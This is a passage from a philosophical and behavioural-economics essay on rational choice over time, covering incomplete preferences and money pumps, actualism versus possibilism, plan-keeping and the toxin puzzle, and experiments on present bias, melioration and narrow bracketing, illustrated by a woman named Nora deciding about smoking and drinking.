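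Bradley tries to answer the objection by distinguishing choosing from picking. We choose when our preferences favour one option, and we pick when they don't, as when we take one of several identical cans of soup from a shelf. Present preferences alone should determine what we choose, but they don't determine what we pick, so we need another way to pick. He suggests picking in a way that fits our earlier choices. By putting $50 in the safari box, you commit yourself to picking that box on Tuesday, even if you made no plan to.

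Bradley defends honouring this commitment on the grounds that you have to pick something, and that a policy of honouring such commitments ensures you never give up free money, just as a policy of regular exercise has benefits even if exercising on a particular Tuesday is not important. This works well for holidays, where you lose nothing by using the past as a tie-breaker. It is less convincing for Abraham, because having no preference between killing his son and saving him does not mean he can pick between them as he would between cans of soup. Bradley allows that a commitment might weaken over time or give way to a change of heart. That could free Abraham to turn back, but it could also free Nora to return to the day job, and then the rule would no longer protect her health.

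### Can others exploit incomplete preferences?

A money pump, a trading scheme that exploits cyclic preferences, can also threaten people with incomplete preferences. Suppose a woman can't rank an apple against an orange, even if a few cents are added to either. A trader offers her an orange for her apple, then offers the apple back for the orange and one cent. If she accepts both offers, she has paid one cent for the apple she started with. Her preferences permit this loss but don't require it, because they also permit her to keep the orange.

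Gustafsson constructs a scheme that does force a loss if she takes his precaution and ignores the past. She has an apple, and the trader announces four offers in advance. Trading ends as soon as she accepts one:

1. Pay one cent and keep the apple.
2. Pay two cents and keep the apple.
3. Exchange the apple for an orange.
4. Exchange the apple for an orange and pay one cent.

She reasons backwards from the fourth offer, where she might keep the apple or pay a cent for the orange. She would accept the orange for nothing at the third offer to avoid the risk of paying for it at the fourth. The second offer is therefore a choice between an apple at a cost of two cents and a free orange, and she might choose either. She accepts the first offer and loses one cent to avoid the risk of losing two. She could have kept the apple for nothing by refusing all four offers.

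The scheme fails under Thornley's rule. If she refuses to pay one cent for the apple, she will not later pay two, and if she refuses the free orange, she will not later pay for it. She can therefore decline the first offer without risk. So whether incomplete preferences can be exploited depends on whether earlier refusals may affect later choices. Gustafsson also assumes that an irrational sequence must contain an irrational choice, unless the person's preferences or beliefs are irrational. Tenenbaum rejects this claim in his account of vague projects.

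Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) extends Thornley's idea to uncertain outcomes. The person looks at the acceptable plans open to her and follows any that wasn't worse than another of them at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that someone who does this while reasoning backwards never accepts a certain loss or misses a certain gain. Both writers are concerned with artificial agents. Thornley, who was answering the claim that advanced artificial agents must maximise expected utility to avoid needless losses, has also proposed using incomplete preferences to design an agent that willingly shuts down when someone presses a button.

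If earlier choices restrict later ones, a person might gradually come to behave as if her preferences were complete. Petersen gives the example of a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once it walks towards the hay, we can predict what it will eat, but this doesn't mean it preferred hay all along. For an agent that doesn't know what choices lie ahead, Petersen proves that no such change occurs unless new options appear. Even then, the change has a limit that depends on how many options the agent can't rank against one another.

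Someone can be safe from exploitation and still ruin her health. Suppose Nora follows Thornley's rule and changes jobs seven times, each time losing 10 points of health and gaining €20,000 a year. She ends up with 10 points of health and a salary of €180,000. If she still values a point of health at between €1,000 and €5,000, she has never taken a job she considers worse than one she turned down.

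## Should a choice be judged by what one will do next or by what one could do next?

Suppose Nora gave up smoking two years ago, and at a party a friend offers her a cigarette. She would enjoy it, and one cigarette followed by no others would do her very little harm. If she smokes it, she could stop there, but she probably won't. Should she decide by what she could do afterwards or by what she will do?

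### Three ways to choose

Tonight Nora can either refuse a cigarette, leaving her no further choice to make, or smoke it. If she smokes it, she will wake up with a craving and have to choose between stopping and buying a pack. If she buys the pack, she will smoke for years. The craving will change how she ranks the outcomes, but her old ranking will return by tomorrow evening.

| Path | Value by tonight's ranking | Value by tomorrow morning's ranking |
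|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | (no second choice) |
| Smoke one, then stop | +2 | 0 |
| Smoke one, then buy a pack | −50 | +5 |

A naive chooser picks the best path open to her and ignores that she might change her mind. Tonight that path is to smoke one and stop, so she smokes. In the morning the pack looks better, so she buys it and ends up with −50.

A sophisticated chooser predicts her later choice and works backwards. She would buy the pack in the morning, because 5 is more than 0. Tonight's choice is therefore between −50 and 0, so she refuses the cigarette. If she isn't sure what she would do, she can weight the outcomes by their probabilities. With these numbers, the cigarette is worth smoking only if her chance of stopping afterwards is above about 96 percent.

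A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and keeps to it. She smokes one cigarette tonight, and in the morning she doesn't buy the pack, even though she would prefer to by then. She gets +2, the best result of the three.

Tonight, though, the naive and the resolute chooser do the same thing, and both may sincerely intend to stop. Nora won't find out which one she is until morning. She loses 50 units if she wrongly thinks she is resolute, and misses out on 2 if she wrongly thinks she isn't.

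Sophisticated choice has a weakness too. According to a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sophisticated chooser will still give in to temptation. Foresight helps Nora tonight, while she can avoid the craving altogether, but once she has smoked the cigarette, foresight gives her no reason to leave the pack in the shop. The handout also criticises a strong form of resoluteness, under which she should follow the ranking she had when she made the plan. This seems to treat her as a machine locked into its program, when in fact she can think again in the morning and needs a reason to keep to a plan she no longer likes.

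### Professor Procrastinate

Moral philosophers have a parallel dispute about obligations, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) explains with the case of Professor Procrastinate. Holly Smith described the original version in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made the case famous in 1986. A graduate student asks Procrastinate to comment on a paper that the student will soon present to employers. There are three possible results:

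- If Procrastinate agrees and writes the comments, the student gets a first-rate job.
- If she declines, the student gets mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate job.
- If she agrees and writes nothing, the student gets no job.

Procrastinate is able to write the comments, but if she agreed, she would freely choose not to.

Possibilists think she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best series of actions she can perform over her life. Actualists think she should decline, because things would go better if she declined than if she agreed. Both can accept that she could write the comments but wouldn't.

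The main objection to possibilism is that following it can lead to disaster. If Procrastinate agrees, as possibilists say she should, she brings about the worst of the three results. Possibilists would say the same even if her failure to write the comments would lead to the student's death.

Possibilists reply that she also has a conditional obligation to decline, given that she won't write the comments, and that a friend who knows her should tell her she ought to decline, even though this is false. Fred Feldman compares her to a child who always does the opposite of what we tell him. If hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, we shouldn't tell him to turn right. But Nora has to advise herself, and she can't usefully tell herself something she believes to be false. She expects to buy the pack, so tonight she needs to know what she ought to do given that she will buy it.

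Actualism, on the other hand, seems to excuse vice. Procrastinate escapes an obligation that a more reliable colleague would have, only because she is unreliable. In a more extreme case, a murderer could kill no one on either day, today or tomorrow. But if he kills no one today, he will kill ten people tomorrow, and if he kills one person today, he will kill no one tomorrow. Actualists must say that he ought to kill one person today.

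Repeatedly excusing a choice because one wouldn't follow through could do lasting damage to a value such as health. By this reasoning, Nora needn't pay for a check-up she wouldn't attend or buy running shoes she wouldn't use. Each decision may save her money, but together they excuse her from looking after her health.

Possibilism can also be too lenient, as the example of Apathetic Andy shows. Tonight he can play video games or read the philosopher Peter Singer, and tomorrow he can give his spare money to charity. Either activity tonight could be part of a best possible series of actions, so possibilists permit both. But he would give the money only if he read Singer tonight.

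Actualism seems more natural when only the person's own interests are at stake. Suppose a woman would do best to buy a plane ticket and board the plane, but she is afraid of flying and wouldn't board. Christopher Woodard finds it hard to believe that the fact that she wouldn't board is irrelevant to whether she should buy the ticket, and he thinks moral choices should work the same way. Michael Zimmerman, a possibilist, replies that in both kinds of case, what a person should do depends on what she can control, and this woman can control whether she boards.

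Jackson and Pargetter accept both that Procrastinate ought to decline and that she ought to agree and then write the comments. She can't do both, but according to a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), she can still do everything she ought. If she agreed and wrote the comments, it would no longer be true that she would fail to write them after agreeing, so she would no longer be obliged to decline.

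They also distinguish between evaluating options and selecting which options to compare. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes them as saying that the right selection depends on the question. If Nora asks whether to take the cigarette, she should compare taking it with refusing it, and the answer is no. If she asks which whole course of action is best, the answer is to smoke one and stop. This view requires giving up the principle that someone who ought to do both a and b ought to do a. It also leaves Nora with two correct answers when her friend offers her the cigarette, and she can act on only one.

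### What a person can settle now

Douglas Portmore's view, called securitism, lies between actualism and possibilism. He first evaluates the fullest courses of action under a person's present control. Roughly, these are courses she would carry out if she now formed the intentions and attitudes that her reasons support. A single act is permissible if it belongs to a permissible course of this kind.

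The attitudes must be reasonable. Suppose that at two o'clock the only way Doug could make sure he ate a healthy dinner instead of pizza at six would be to convince himself that his life depended on it. He has no obligation to believe this, so at two o'clock he has no obligation to eat the healthy dinner either.

Under securitism, whether the professor in Procrastinate should agree to write comments for a student depends on whether deciding now to write them would lead her to do so. In one version of the case, she would agree while intending to let the student down, but if she instead decided now to agree and write the comments, she would write them. She should therefore agree. In the other version, she wouldn't write them whatever she decided now, so she should decline.

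Similarly, whether Nora should smoke tonight depends on whether a decision to smoke only one would hold against tomorrow's craving. If it would, she can smoke one and stop, as a resolute chooser would. If no decision she could make tonight would hold, she should refuse, as a sophisticated chooser would. This seems right, but she may not know whether her decision would hold. Her best evidence is how well similar decisions have held before.

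Critics object that securitism still excuses bad conduct when a person can't prevent it in advance. In a case based on one by Jacob Ross, Sally has an excellent character, but kidnappers will corrupt it through no fault of hers. In five years she will be able to refrain from killing anyone, but nothing she can intend today would ensure that she does. At best, she can ensure today that she will kill one person instead of two. So securitism today permits a course of action that includes killing one person in five years, but when the day comes it forbids her to kill anyone.

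Defenders reply that Sally should treat future conduct she can't now control as she would another person's. On this view, Nora should tonight take tomorrow's craving as a fact and plan around it. But in the shop tomorrow, stopping will be under her control again, so she can't excuse buying the pack by saying that she couldn't have prevented it the night before.

Writers in this debate usually assume that there is a fact about what a person would freely do. *Probabilism* proposes an alternative to actualism and possibilism for those who think that freedom requires an open future. Even if there is no fact yet about whether Nora would stop, she can estimate the probability that she would and compare it with the 96 percent she needs.

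### Reasons to keep to a plan

The philosopher Michael Bratman offers a reason for Nora to keep to her plan in the morning, even though she would rather have the pack. He points out that people achieve complicated aims by planning, and that plans are useless unless people take them seriously. He thinks there is some rational pressure to keep to a plan as long as nothing is wrong with it. This pressure would also have helped Abraham, who set out to sacrifice his son and might then have turned back.

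Bratman adds a no-regret condition, under which a person should keep to her plan despite her present preference if, at the end, she would be glad to have kept to it and would regret having abandoned it. By tomorrow evening Nora will be glad if she left the pack in the shop and sorry if she bought it, so she should keep to her plan. Bratman allows exceptions, because regret can be misguided. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he has more recently suggested that there may be rational pressure on a person in Nora's position to change her preference rather than act against it.

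David Gauthier and Edward McClennen give plans more authority. They think a rational person deliberates in the way that best serves her concerns. This sometimes requires her to carry out a plan she did well to adopt, even when another action would now serve those concerns better.

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) is the standard test of how far such resoluteness should go. A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it to get the money, but you may not hire a hypnotist or arrange extra incentives to make yourself drink it.

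Most people would gladly be ill for a day for a million dollars. But by tomorrow afternoon you will already have the money or have missed it, and drinking will only make you ill. If you know tonight that you will have no reason to drink tomorrow, you will expect not to, and it is hard to intend something you are confident you won't do.

Gauthier and McClennen hold that a rational person forms the intention, collects the money and drinks the toxin. Suppose the illness is as bad as losing $10,000. Someone who reasons as they recommend ends up $990,000 better off. Someone who always chooses the best action available at the time can't form the intention and gets nothing.

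But it can be rational to acquire a disposition and not rational to act on it. In an example of Derek Parfit's, a robber threatens to shoot Moe's children unless Moe opens his safe. Moe takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, and he begs the robber to kill the children. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber has nothing to gain by staying. Taking the drug was rational, but what Moe says under its influence isn't. In the same way, it might pay to be someone who would drink the toxin, although drinking it would be a mistake. Gauthier or McClennen could answer that Moe has stopped reasoning, whereas the person with the toxin is still following the reasoning that earned the money.

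Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticises both of their responses. He also examines the two lessons Kavka drew from the puzzle, one about the nature of intention and the other about what follows when the reasons for intending something differ from the reasons for doing it.

Bratman's condition gives a different answer from theirs. If you had the million and then didn't drink, you would be rich and well and regret nothing. You may therefore abandon the plan, and since you can foresee this at midnight, you can't rationally form the intention to drink. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, agrees that considering future regret is an especially compelling way to resolve the puzzle. Most philosophers agree that the self-torturer should resist the temptation to keep advancing, but there is no general agreement that drinking the toxin is rational.

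Nora doesn't need the stronger view to protect her health. When she keeps to her plan and leaves the pack in the shop, she still gains something she will value by evening, whereas the person who drinks the toxin gains nothing more by drinking it.

Regret is less helpful when harm accumulates over many steps. At sixty, Nora may regret twenty-five years of drinking without regretting any particular glass, because one glass fewer would have left her almost as ill. The no-regret condition therefore rules out tonight's glass only if drinking it would lead to many others. Bratman has to make a similar claim about the self-torturer.

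### Stopping at 26 instead of 25

Suppose the self-torturer plans to stop at setting 25, but when he gets there, he prefers to go on to 26. Bratman thinks he should ask himself what would happen if he abandoned his plan. The reasonable answer, according to Bratman, is that he would follow "the slippery slope all the way down" to the last setting. He would certainly regret that, so he should stop at 25.

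Tenenbaum and Raffman ask what would be irrational about the man going on from 25 to 26 and stopping there. He would have more money, he couldn't feel the difference in pain, and 26 is still an acceptable setting. They also see no reason for him to expect to continue all the way to the top setting. Some people may be able to stop only at a setting they have planned, but a rational person knows that the last setting is unacceptable and can stop before it without a plan. Tenenbaum and Raffman make the same objection to Duncan MacIntosh, who suggests picking a stopping point at random from a range of safe settings. If the random number is 25 and the man stops at 26, he has done equally well.

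Bratman argues that the self-torturer's reason for moving past setting 25 will still apply at 26. If that reason is good enough for abandoning his plan to stop at 25, it seems good enough for continuing past 26 too. Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that he may stop at any acceptable setting, even if he had the same reason to stop at the previous one.

Bratman's slippery slope is unconvincing as a claim about every rational person, but it can be a sensible prediction about a particular one, and the slide doesn't have to be certain to be a reason to stop. Suppose stopping at 26 is better than stopping at 25 by 1 unit, and sliding to the top is worse than stopping at 25 by 500 units. Going on to 26 is then a good bet only if the chance of sliding is less than 1 in 501, or about 0.2 percent. Someone who has often broken such plans can hardly be that confident of stopping at 26.

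This reason to stop at 25 differs from the no-regret condition. If the chance of sliding is 1 percent, he will probably stop in time and regret nothing, yet he still shouldn't take the risk. He also no longer has this reason if he has very good evidence that he would stop at 26. His plan matters here because of what would probably happen if he broke it, so he may break it if that danger is small enough.

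White doesn't think the example of 25 and 26 refutes plan-based answers, because it only shows what they have to explain. He objects instead that these answers don't apply to someone who never makes a plan. Suppose a man assumes he will stop before the pain gets too bad, but he takes the money every week and ends up at 1,000. He hasn't abandoned any plan, yet he has clearly gone wrong. We might blame him for not planning, but another man who made no plan and stopped in time would have avoided the main mistake.

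### Portmore's answer to the self-torturer

Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, tries to meet both objections. He rejects actualism and possibilism here as well. Under possibilism, the man should advance from every setting, because he could always stop at the next one. Under actualism, a man who would go all the way once he started should refuse even the first payment. Portmore thinks that a man who would stop at 50 if he resolved now to do so should make that resolution and take the payments.

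On Portmore's "compromise view", the self-torturer should keep advancing, but he must resolve to stop at some acceptable setting once going on without a resolution risks taking him past all of them. This explains White's two cases. The man who ended up at 1,000 went wrong each week he advanced without the resolution he needed. The man who stopped in time without a plan did nothing wrong. Someone who gets only one offer may accept it without a resolution.

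To explain why a man who has resolved to stop at 50 shouldn't go on to 51, Portmore starts by admitting that he would prefer to be at 51. But there are only two ways he could get there:

- He could knock the dial by accident. He has no control over this, so it isn't something he ought to do.
- He could reconsider his resolution because he wants another payment. But he made the resolution in order to resist exactly this temptation.

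Portmore holds that when a person has properly made a resolution to defeat an inclination, she has decisive reason not to let that inclination lead her to reconsider it, unless something relevant has changed. He also argues that no one can be obligated to do something she could do only by responding badly to her reasons. So it can't be true that the man ought to go on to 51, even though he prefers it.

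The exception for relevant changes comes from a problem that Andreou raised for a simpler rule. Suppose a woman books a yoga retreat because she knows that by spring break she will want to work on her dissertation instead. When the break comes, she gives the dissertation priority over the retreat, and it doesn't seem irrational for her to cancel. Portmore agrees, because her priorities have changed. But if she booked the retreat to avoid burning out, and still cares more about this than about working through the break, she should go.

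This exception matters more for Nora than for the self-torturer, whose preferences never change. In the morning she prefers the pack. Portmore's principle tells her to keep her resolution if she still cares more about her health than about relief from the craving, but not if the craving has really changed her priorities. In her numerical example, her whole ranking changes for the morning, so she may lose the principle's protection just when she needs it.

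Portmore's view also has an odd consequence. He says that if the man at 50 could take a pill that would make him advance to 51 and stay there, he should take it, because he prefers that outcome. So the man should take a pill that would make him turn the dial, but it isn't true that he ought to turn it himself. The man could extend his resolution to cover pills, but Tenenbaum and Raffman would again ask what is wrong with breaking it to reach an acceptable setting that he prefers.

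Portmore accepts the principle mainly because he finds it intuitive. He doesn't base it on regret or on the good consequences of being resolute. But it also seems intuitive that a man who stops safely at 26 has done nothing irrational, so appealing to intuition doesn't settle the disagreement.

Someone who follows Portmore's advice also has to recognise when a resolution has become necessary. This is easier for the self-torturer, who can try out the higher settings, than for Nora, who may see no need for one as long as she expects to cut down in time.

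## Do people judge their choices one at a time?

Nora can resolve to stop before her drinking becomes dangerous only if she thinks beyond the next drink. Psychologists and economists have tested whether people think this way, mostly by offering them small sums of money, gambles and snacks. Their work suggests several ways she could ruin her health while caring about it throughout. She might give extra weight to tonight's pleasure, overlook how tonight's drink affects later evenings, or judge each drink as if it were the only one.

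### Present bias

Suppose a drink gives Nora 10 units of pleasure at once and does 14 units of harm to her health later, and she counts anything in the future at half its value. On Monday she thinks about Friday's party. Both the pleasure and the harm are in the future, so the drink scores 5 − 7 = −2, and she decides to refuse it. On Friday the pleasure is immediate and counts in full, while the harm still counts as 7. The drink now scores 10 − 7 = +3, so she takes it.

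If she faces this choice every day, she will drink every day and always intend to stop tomorrow. Without the halving, each drink is a loss of 4 units, so over a year she loses 1,460 units.

To change her mind like this, Nora must discount more steeply over the first stretch of waiting than over later ones. If she instead took a fixed percentage off everything for each day she had to wait, which economists call exponential discounting, Friday's pleasure and the later harm would both seem smaller on Monday than on Friday, but by the same proportion. Whichever seemed greater on Friday would also have seemed greater on Monday, so this ordinary kind of impatience can't explain her change of mind.

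Psychologists often describe such a pattern with a formula called hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + kD, where D is the delay and k measures the person's impatience. *Choice bundling, unpacked* (Stein and Madden, 2021) gives an example with a k of 0.003 per day. For this person, $1,000 in a year is worth about $477 today, so they prefer $500 now. But if both payments are a year further away, the $500 is worth about $239 and the $1,000 about $313, so they prefer to wait for the $1,000.

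Many experiments have found such reversals. According to the psychiatrist George Ainslie, people didn't show them with small amounts of money paid during a single session, but they regularly do when the reward is relief from a loud noise or when they have to wait weeks, months or years for the money.

The size of the bias is less clear. Ainslie, Harrison and colleagues (2018), in *Do People Bundle Sequences of Choices?*, offered people a choice between a smaller sum of real money soon and a larger sum four weeks later. Apart from a discount that grew with the length of the wait, people valued a payment only about 3 percent less because it was not immediate. If Nora's present bias were this weak, she would mistakenly choose a pleasure worth 10 units only if it reduced her health by between 10 and 10.3 units. She would refuse the drink that reduces it by 14. Even so, a net loss of 0.3 units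 every day would add up to about 110 units in a year.

Choices about money may also be a poor guide to how strongly wine tempts people. Someone who receives $100 today doesn't have to enjoy it today, whereas a drink or relief from noise brings pleasure at once. So a person could have a weak bias for money and a strong one for drinking.

If Nora has present bias, she can know exactly what alcohol does to her liver and still drink, because she weighs that knowledge differently on Friday than on Monday.

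### Choosing whatever pays more now

Nora could make a similar mistake without any present bias. Herrnstein and Prelec (1991), in *Melioration*, describe people who choose whatever is most rewarding now and ignore how their choices affect later rewards. They argue that such people can predictably do badly by their own standards in choices spread over time, such as those about exercise and saving.

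Suppose someone chooses repeatedly between A and B, and x is the share of their recent choices that were A. A gives 10 − 8x units and B gives 7 − 8x. A gives 3 units more than B whatever x is. But someone who always chooses A gets 2 units each time, and someone who always chooses B gets 7.

To see why, suppose x is calculated over the last ten choices. Choosing A instead of B brings an extra 3 units now, but it raises x by 0.1 for the next ten choices, so each of them yields 0.8 units less. The total reduction is 8 units, so choosing A loses 5 units overall. Someone who took this reduction into account would choose B every time, except near the end of the series, and wouldn't need to evaluate the series as a whole. Melioration, unlike present bias, is therefore a case of overlooked harm.

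Frequent drinking makes evenings less enjoyable, with or without a drink, but drinking always seems the better option tonight. The damage can even strengthen the habit. *Utility Maximization and Melioration* (Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1993) gives the example of a workaholic whose long hours spoil his life at home, which makes work seem more attractive by comparison.

Herrnstein and colleagues tested melioration with a "money machine", a computer display with two coin dispensers. In one version, with 24 participants, every coin was worth one cent but took time to fall. One dispenser was always two seconds faster than the other, but the more often a participant had used it in the last ten choices, the slower both became. Participants would have earned the most by always using the slower dispenser. Each completed two sessions, and in the one with exactly this design, they chose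 the faster dispenser almost 80 percent of the time.

In another version, with 20 participants, recent choices affected the value of the coins instead of how quickly they came. One dispenser always paid 0.3 cents more, but using it reduced the value of later coins from both. Participants chose this dispenser only about 30 percent of the time. The harm was probably easier to notice in this version because the screen showed each coin's value as a number, whereas participants had to estimate the delays. Herrnstein and colleagues add that a delay is unpleasant immediately, while people spend their winnings only after the experiment, so impatience may also explain part of the difference.

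People did worse when the effects of a choice lasted longer. In another experiment with delays, participants chose the tempting dispenser about 46 percent of the time when only their last three choices mattered, and about 85 percent when the last ten did. Ten choices took less than a minute, whereas Nora's drinking can affect her liver for decades.

Would it help to tell people about the harm? Herrnstein and colleagues divided 36 people into three equal groups and gave them different instructions:

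| Instructions | Share of tempting choices in the final third |
|---|---|
| No hint | 86% |
| Repeated choices may change the speed of one or both dispensers | 73% |
| Repeatedly choosing one dispenser speeds up both, and repeatedly choosing the other slows both down | 40% |

Even with the most explicit hint, only three of the twelve participants came close to the best strategy. Some who ignored the hints said they hadn't fully believed them, or that their own results seemed to contradict them. This is understandable, since the tempting dispenser was faster every time they tried it. The group with the vaguer hint did worse as the session went on, making the tempting choice 58 percent of the time in the first two thirds and 73 percent in the last third.

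*Individuals' insight into intrapersonal externalities* (Stillwell and Tunney, 2012) reviews later experiments, which had mixed results. A similar hint had no effect in a 1996 study. In 1999, researchers reduced the immediate advantage of the tempting option, which helped, but participants still chose it about half the time. In 2002, Tunney and Shanks got people to choose well by regularly telling them how their results compared with the best possible ones and giving them about 1,000 choices in which to learn.

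Another way to help is to show the immediate gain and the later loss separately. In Stillwell and Tunney's experiment, 49 people played eight rounds of a game with two buttons. One button always gave 10 points and the other 5, but the 10-point button used up the round faster. Pressing only the 10-point button would earn 530 points in a round, compared with 750 for pressing only the 5-point button. A display showed how much of the round remained, and participants increasingly chose the 5-point button as they gained experience. Those paid according to their results did no better than those paid a fixed fee.

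The successful players didn't need to understand the whole system. They had learned that one button usually raised the cost of the next choice and the other lowered it, but not necessarily that the cost depended on their last ten choices. Similarly, Nora could choose well without fully understanding liver disease if she could see the damage rise when she drank and fall when she didn't.

She gets much less help than these players. No one can show her how healthy she would be now if she had drunk less, and she can't repeat the twenty-five years to learn from them. Herrnstein and colleagues mention that people hear plenty from coworkers and family about how many evenings they spend at the office, but have very little information about how close they are to a serious drinking problem.

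### Judging each choice as if it were the only one

People bracket narrowly when they make each choice separately, and broadly when they make many choices together. Suppose that drinking on n evenings a week gives Nora 3n units of pleasure and does n² units of harm. If she drinks on one evening, she gains 3 − 1 = 2 units. If she judges every evening as if it were the only one that week, each seems to offer this gain, so she drinks on all seven. But seven evenings give her 21 units of pleasure and do 49 units of harm, for a loss of 28. She would have done best to drink on only one or two evenings.

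Nora can judge her drinking evenings one at a time, without planning the whole week, as long as she remembers the earlier ones. If she has already drunk on four evenings, a fifth raises the harm from 16 units to 25, and she can see that 9 more units of harm aren't worth 3 units of pleasure. Her mistake is to compare a week with one drinking evening to a week with none, when neither is still possible.

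The best-known evidence comes from a pair of gambles that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1981. They asked 150 people to look at two decisions together and then make both:

- Take a sure gain of $240, or a 25 percent chance of gaining $1,000.
- Take a sure loss of $750, or a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000.

Most people chose the sure gain in the first decision, most chose the gamble in the second, and 73 percent chose both. That pair gives a 25 percent chance of gaining $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. Only 3 percent chose the opposite pair, which gives a 25 percent chance of gaining $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750. The opposite pair is $10 better in either outcome, with the same chances.

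These choices were hypothetical. Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, repeated the experiment in a laboratory with real money, and 28 percent of participants still chose the worse pair. The proportion was higher in a representative survey about large hypothetical sums. No laboratory participants chose the worse pair when they were shown the combined outcomes instead of two separate decisions.

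This last result shows that people wanted the extra money but hadn't added up the two decisions. Their attitude to risk can't explain their choices, because the better pair pays more with the same probabilities. *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021) adds that the two pairs are about equally complicated, so a preference for simple options can't explain the result either.

Rabin and Weizsäcker also prove that for almost anyone who brackets narrowly, there is some pair of simple, independent decisions in which she will choose a combination that is clearly worse than another available one. The only exception is someone whose attitude to a given bet is the same however rich or poor she is. For her, the outcome of one bet never affects whether she should take another, so she loses nothing by deciding separately. Nora isn't in this position, because the harm a drink does depends on how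 many others she has.

Ellis and Freeman (2024), in *Revealing choice bracketing*, tested directly for both broad and narrow bracketing. Earlier researchers had often assumed that anyone who failed to bracket broadly must be bracketing narrowly. In three experiments, participants divided money between investments, divided money between people, or shopped for imaginary goods that the experimenters would convert into cash. Each experiment included decisions split into parts, but participants were paid only for the combined result. If two parts offered the same options, for instance, a narrow bracketer should have chosen the same thing in both.

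In each experiment, between 40 and 43 percent of participants made choices consistent with narrow bracketing, and between 0 and 16 percent made choices consistent with broad bracketing. Most of the others didn't fit either pattern perfectly. After accounting for how precise each theory's predictions were, Ellis and Freeman concluded that narrow bracketing best described 74 percent of participants.

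The shopping experiment makes it unlikely that participants were just bad at arithmetic. According to the appendix to *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, 91 percent of purchases earned the highest possible payment when a decision had only one part. When a decision had two parts, most purchases closely matched the predictions of narrow bracketing, although in one task many people bought one more apple than predicted.

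People also bracket narrowly when they decide how much to work. Fallucchi (2021), in *Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices*, offered jobs to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Two groups were offered the same total work and pay, but one group saw the totals while the other saw the offer in a way that let them overlook part of the total. The presentation changed average willingness to work by 13 to 28 percent. Since considering the total took hardly any effort, the study concludes that narrow bracketing can't have been a sensible way to save effort.

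However, deciding several things together can also cause mistakes. In *Diversification Bias*, Read and Loewenstein (1995) found that people who choose several items in advance pick more variety than people who choose each item just before consuming it, which they consider a bias. Someone who plans a week of dinners on Sunday may choose fish for Thursday just to avoid repeating a meal, and then regret it on Thursday.

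### Does it help to see a choice as part of a series?

If people harm themselves by judging choices one at a time, it seems they should do better when they consider a whole series. The present bias example shows when this works. Suppose Nora must decide today either to drink every day for the next few days, starting today, or not to drink at all. Today's drink scores +3, and each later one scores −2. Over two days the total is +1, so she drinks, but over three days it is −1, so she refuses. She is as biased as before, but combining three days' choices leads her to the better result.

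But if she can decide again each day, she has a third option: drink today and abstain afterwards. This plan scores +3 and seems better than abstaining altogether. Tomorrow the same plan will again seem best, so thinking about the series may only make it easier for her to drink today.

In 2001, Kirby and Guastello tested the effect of grouping choices. According to the systematic review *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, they offered people a series of choices between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. One group chose freely each time. A second group did too, but the researchers suggested to them that their first choice would usually predict their later ones. A third group had to make a single choice for the whole series. The group that made a single choice was the most patient, and the group that received the suggestion was more patient than the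 group that simply chose freely.

The results support the idea that grouping choices increases self-control, but Ainslie and colleagues point out several weaknesses. Kirby and Guastello told participants that they would choose again later, but never asked them to. They also told one group that the present choice was the best indication of later ones, which was the idea they were testing. Participants may have become more patient because they guessed what the researchers wanted.

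In *The relationship between addiction and reward bundling*, Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues repeated much of the experiment in 2011 with 30 smokers and 30 non-smokers. Each person made or was bound by four decisions, two weeks apart, and received the money they had chosen. Smokers were more patient when the researchers encouraged or forced them to consider the series, but non-smokers were not, perhaps because they already thought about their choices as a series. The result needs confirmation because there were only 30 smokers, divided among three groups.

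The larger experiment by Ainslie and colleagues had 230 participants and real payments. Some people chose between a smaller sum and a larger, later one, one choice at a time. Others saw two or three such choices side by side, with different payment dates, and could answer each as they liked. The estimated share of people who fitted exponential discounting was about 30 percent when they saw the choices singly and about 74 percent when they saw them together. Exponential discounters don't change their minds just because a reward gets closer, so this suggests that grouping choices makes people more consistent.

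It doesn't show that grouping made them more patient. Their estimated discount rates rose slightly instead of falling, although the change was small enough to be due to chance. Someone can also be consistent while caring very little about the future. Nora would ruin her health just as surely if she consistently ignored her old age.

Stein and Madden found clearer evidence of greater patience, but with hypothetical money. They asked 252 people online to choose between $500 now and $1,000 later, paid in one, three or nine instalments. They kept the totals the same because people tend to be more patient about larger sums, which could have been mistaken for an effect of grouping. Participants were willing to wait longer when a choice covered more instalments.

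Hyperbolic discounting predicts this. In Stein and Madden's illustration, a person who prefers $500 now to $1,000 in a year must choose between three yearly payments of $500 starting now and three of $1,000 starting in a year. To this person, the larger payments are worth about $1,024 in total today and the smaller ones about $895, so the person prefers to wait. For smokers, grouping may affect how they see future harm more than how they see future rewards, as the title of *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* indicates.

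In most of these experiments, people either made all their choices at once or had reason to think the first would predict the rest. Khan and Dhar (2007), in *Where There Is a Way, Is There a Will?*, found the opposite effect when people expected to choose again freely. In their first experiment, 80 students chose a film to rent. Of those who knew of only one choice, 57.5 percent picked an undemanding film, such as a comedy, over a more serious one, compared with 80 percent of those who expected to choose another film the following week.

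Khan and Dhar explain this by optimism. People expect to do the right thing next time, so they feel less guilty about indulging now. In a test of this explanation, 67 percent of participants predicted that they would choose a serious magazine the following week, but only 36 percent of a similar group actually did. Another experiment changed what people expected. Its 160 participants chose between a large cookie and a plain fat-free yogurt:

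| What participants expected next week | Share who chose the cookie now |
|---|---|
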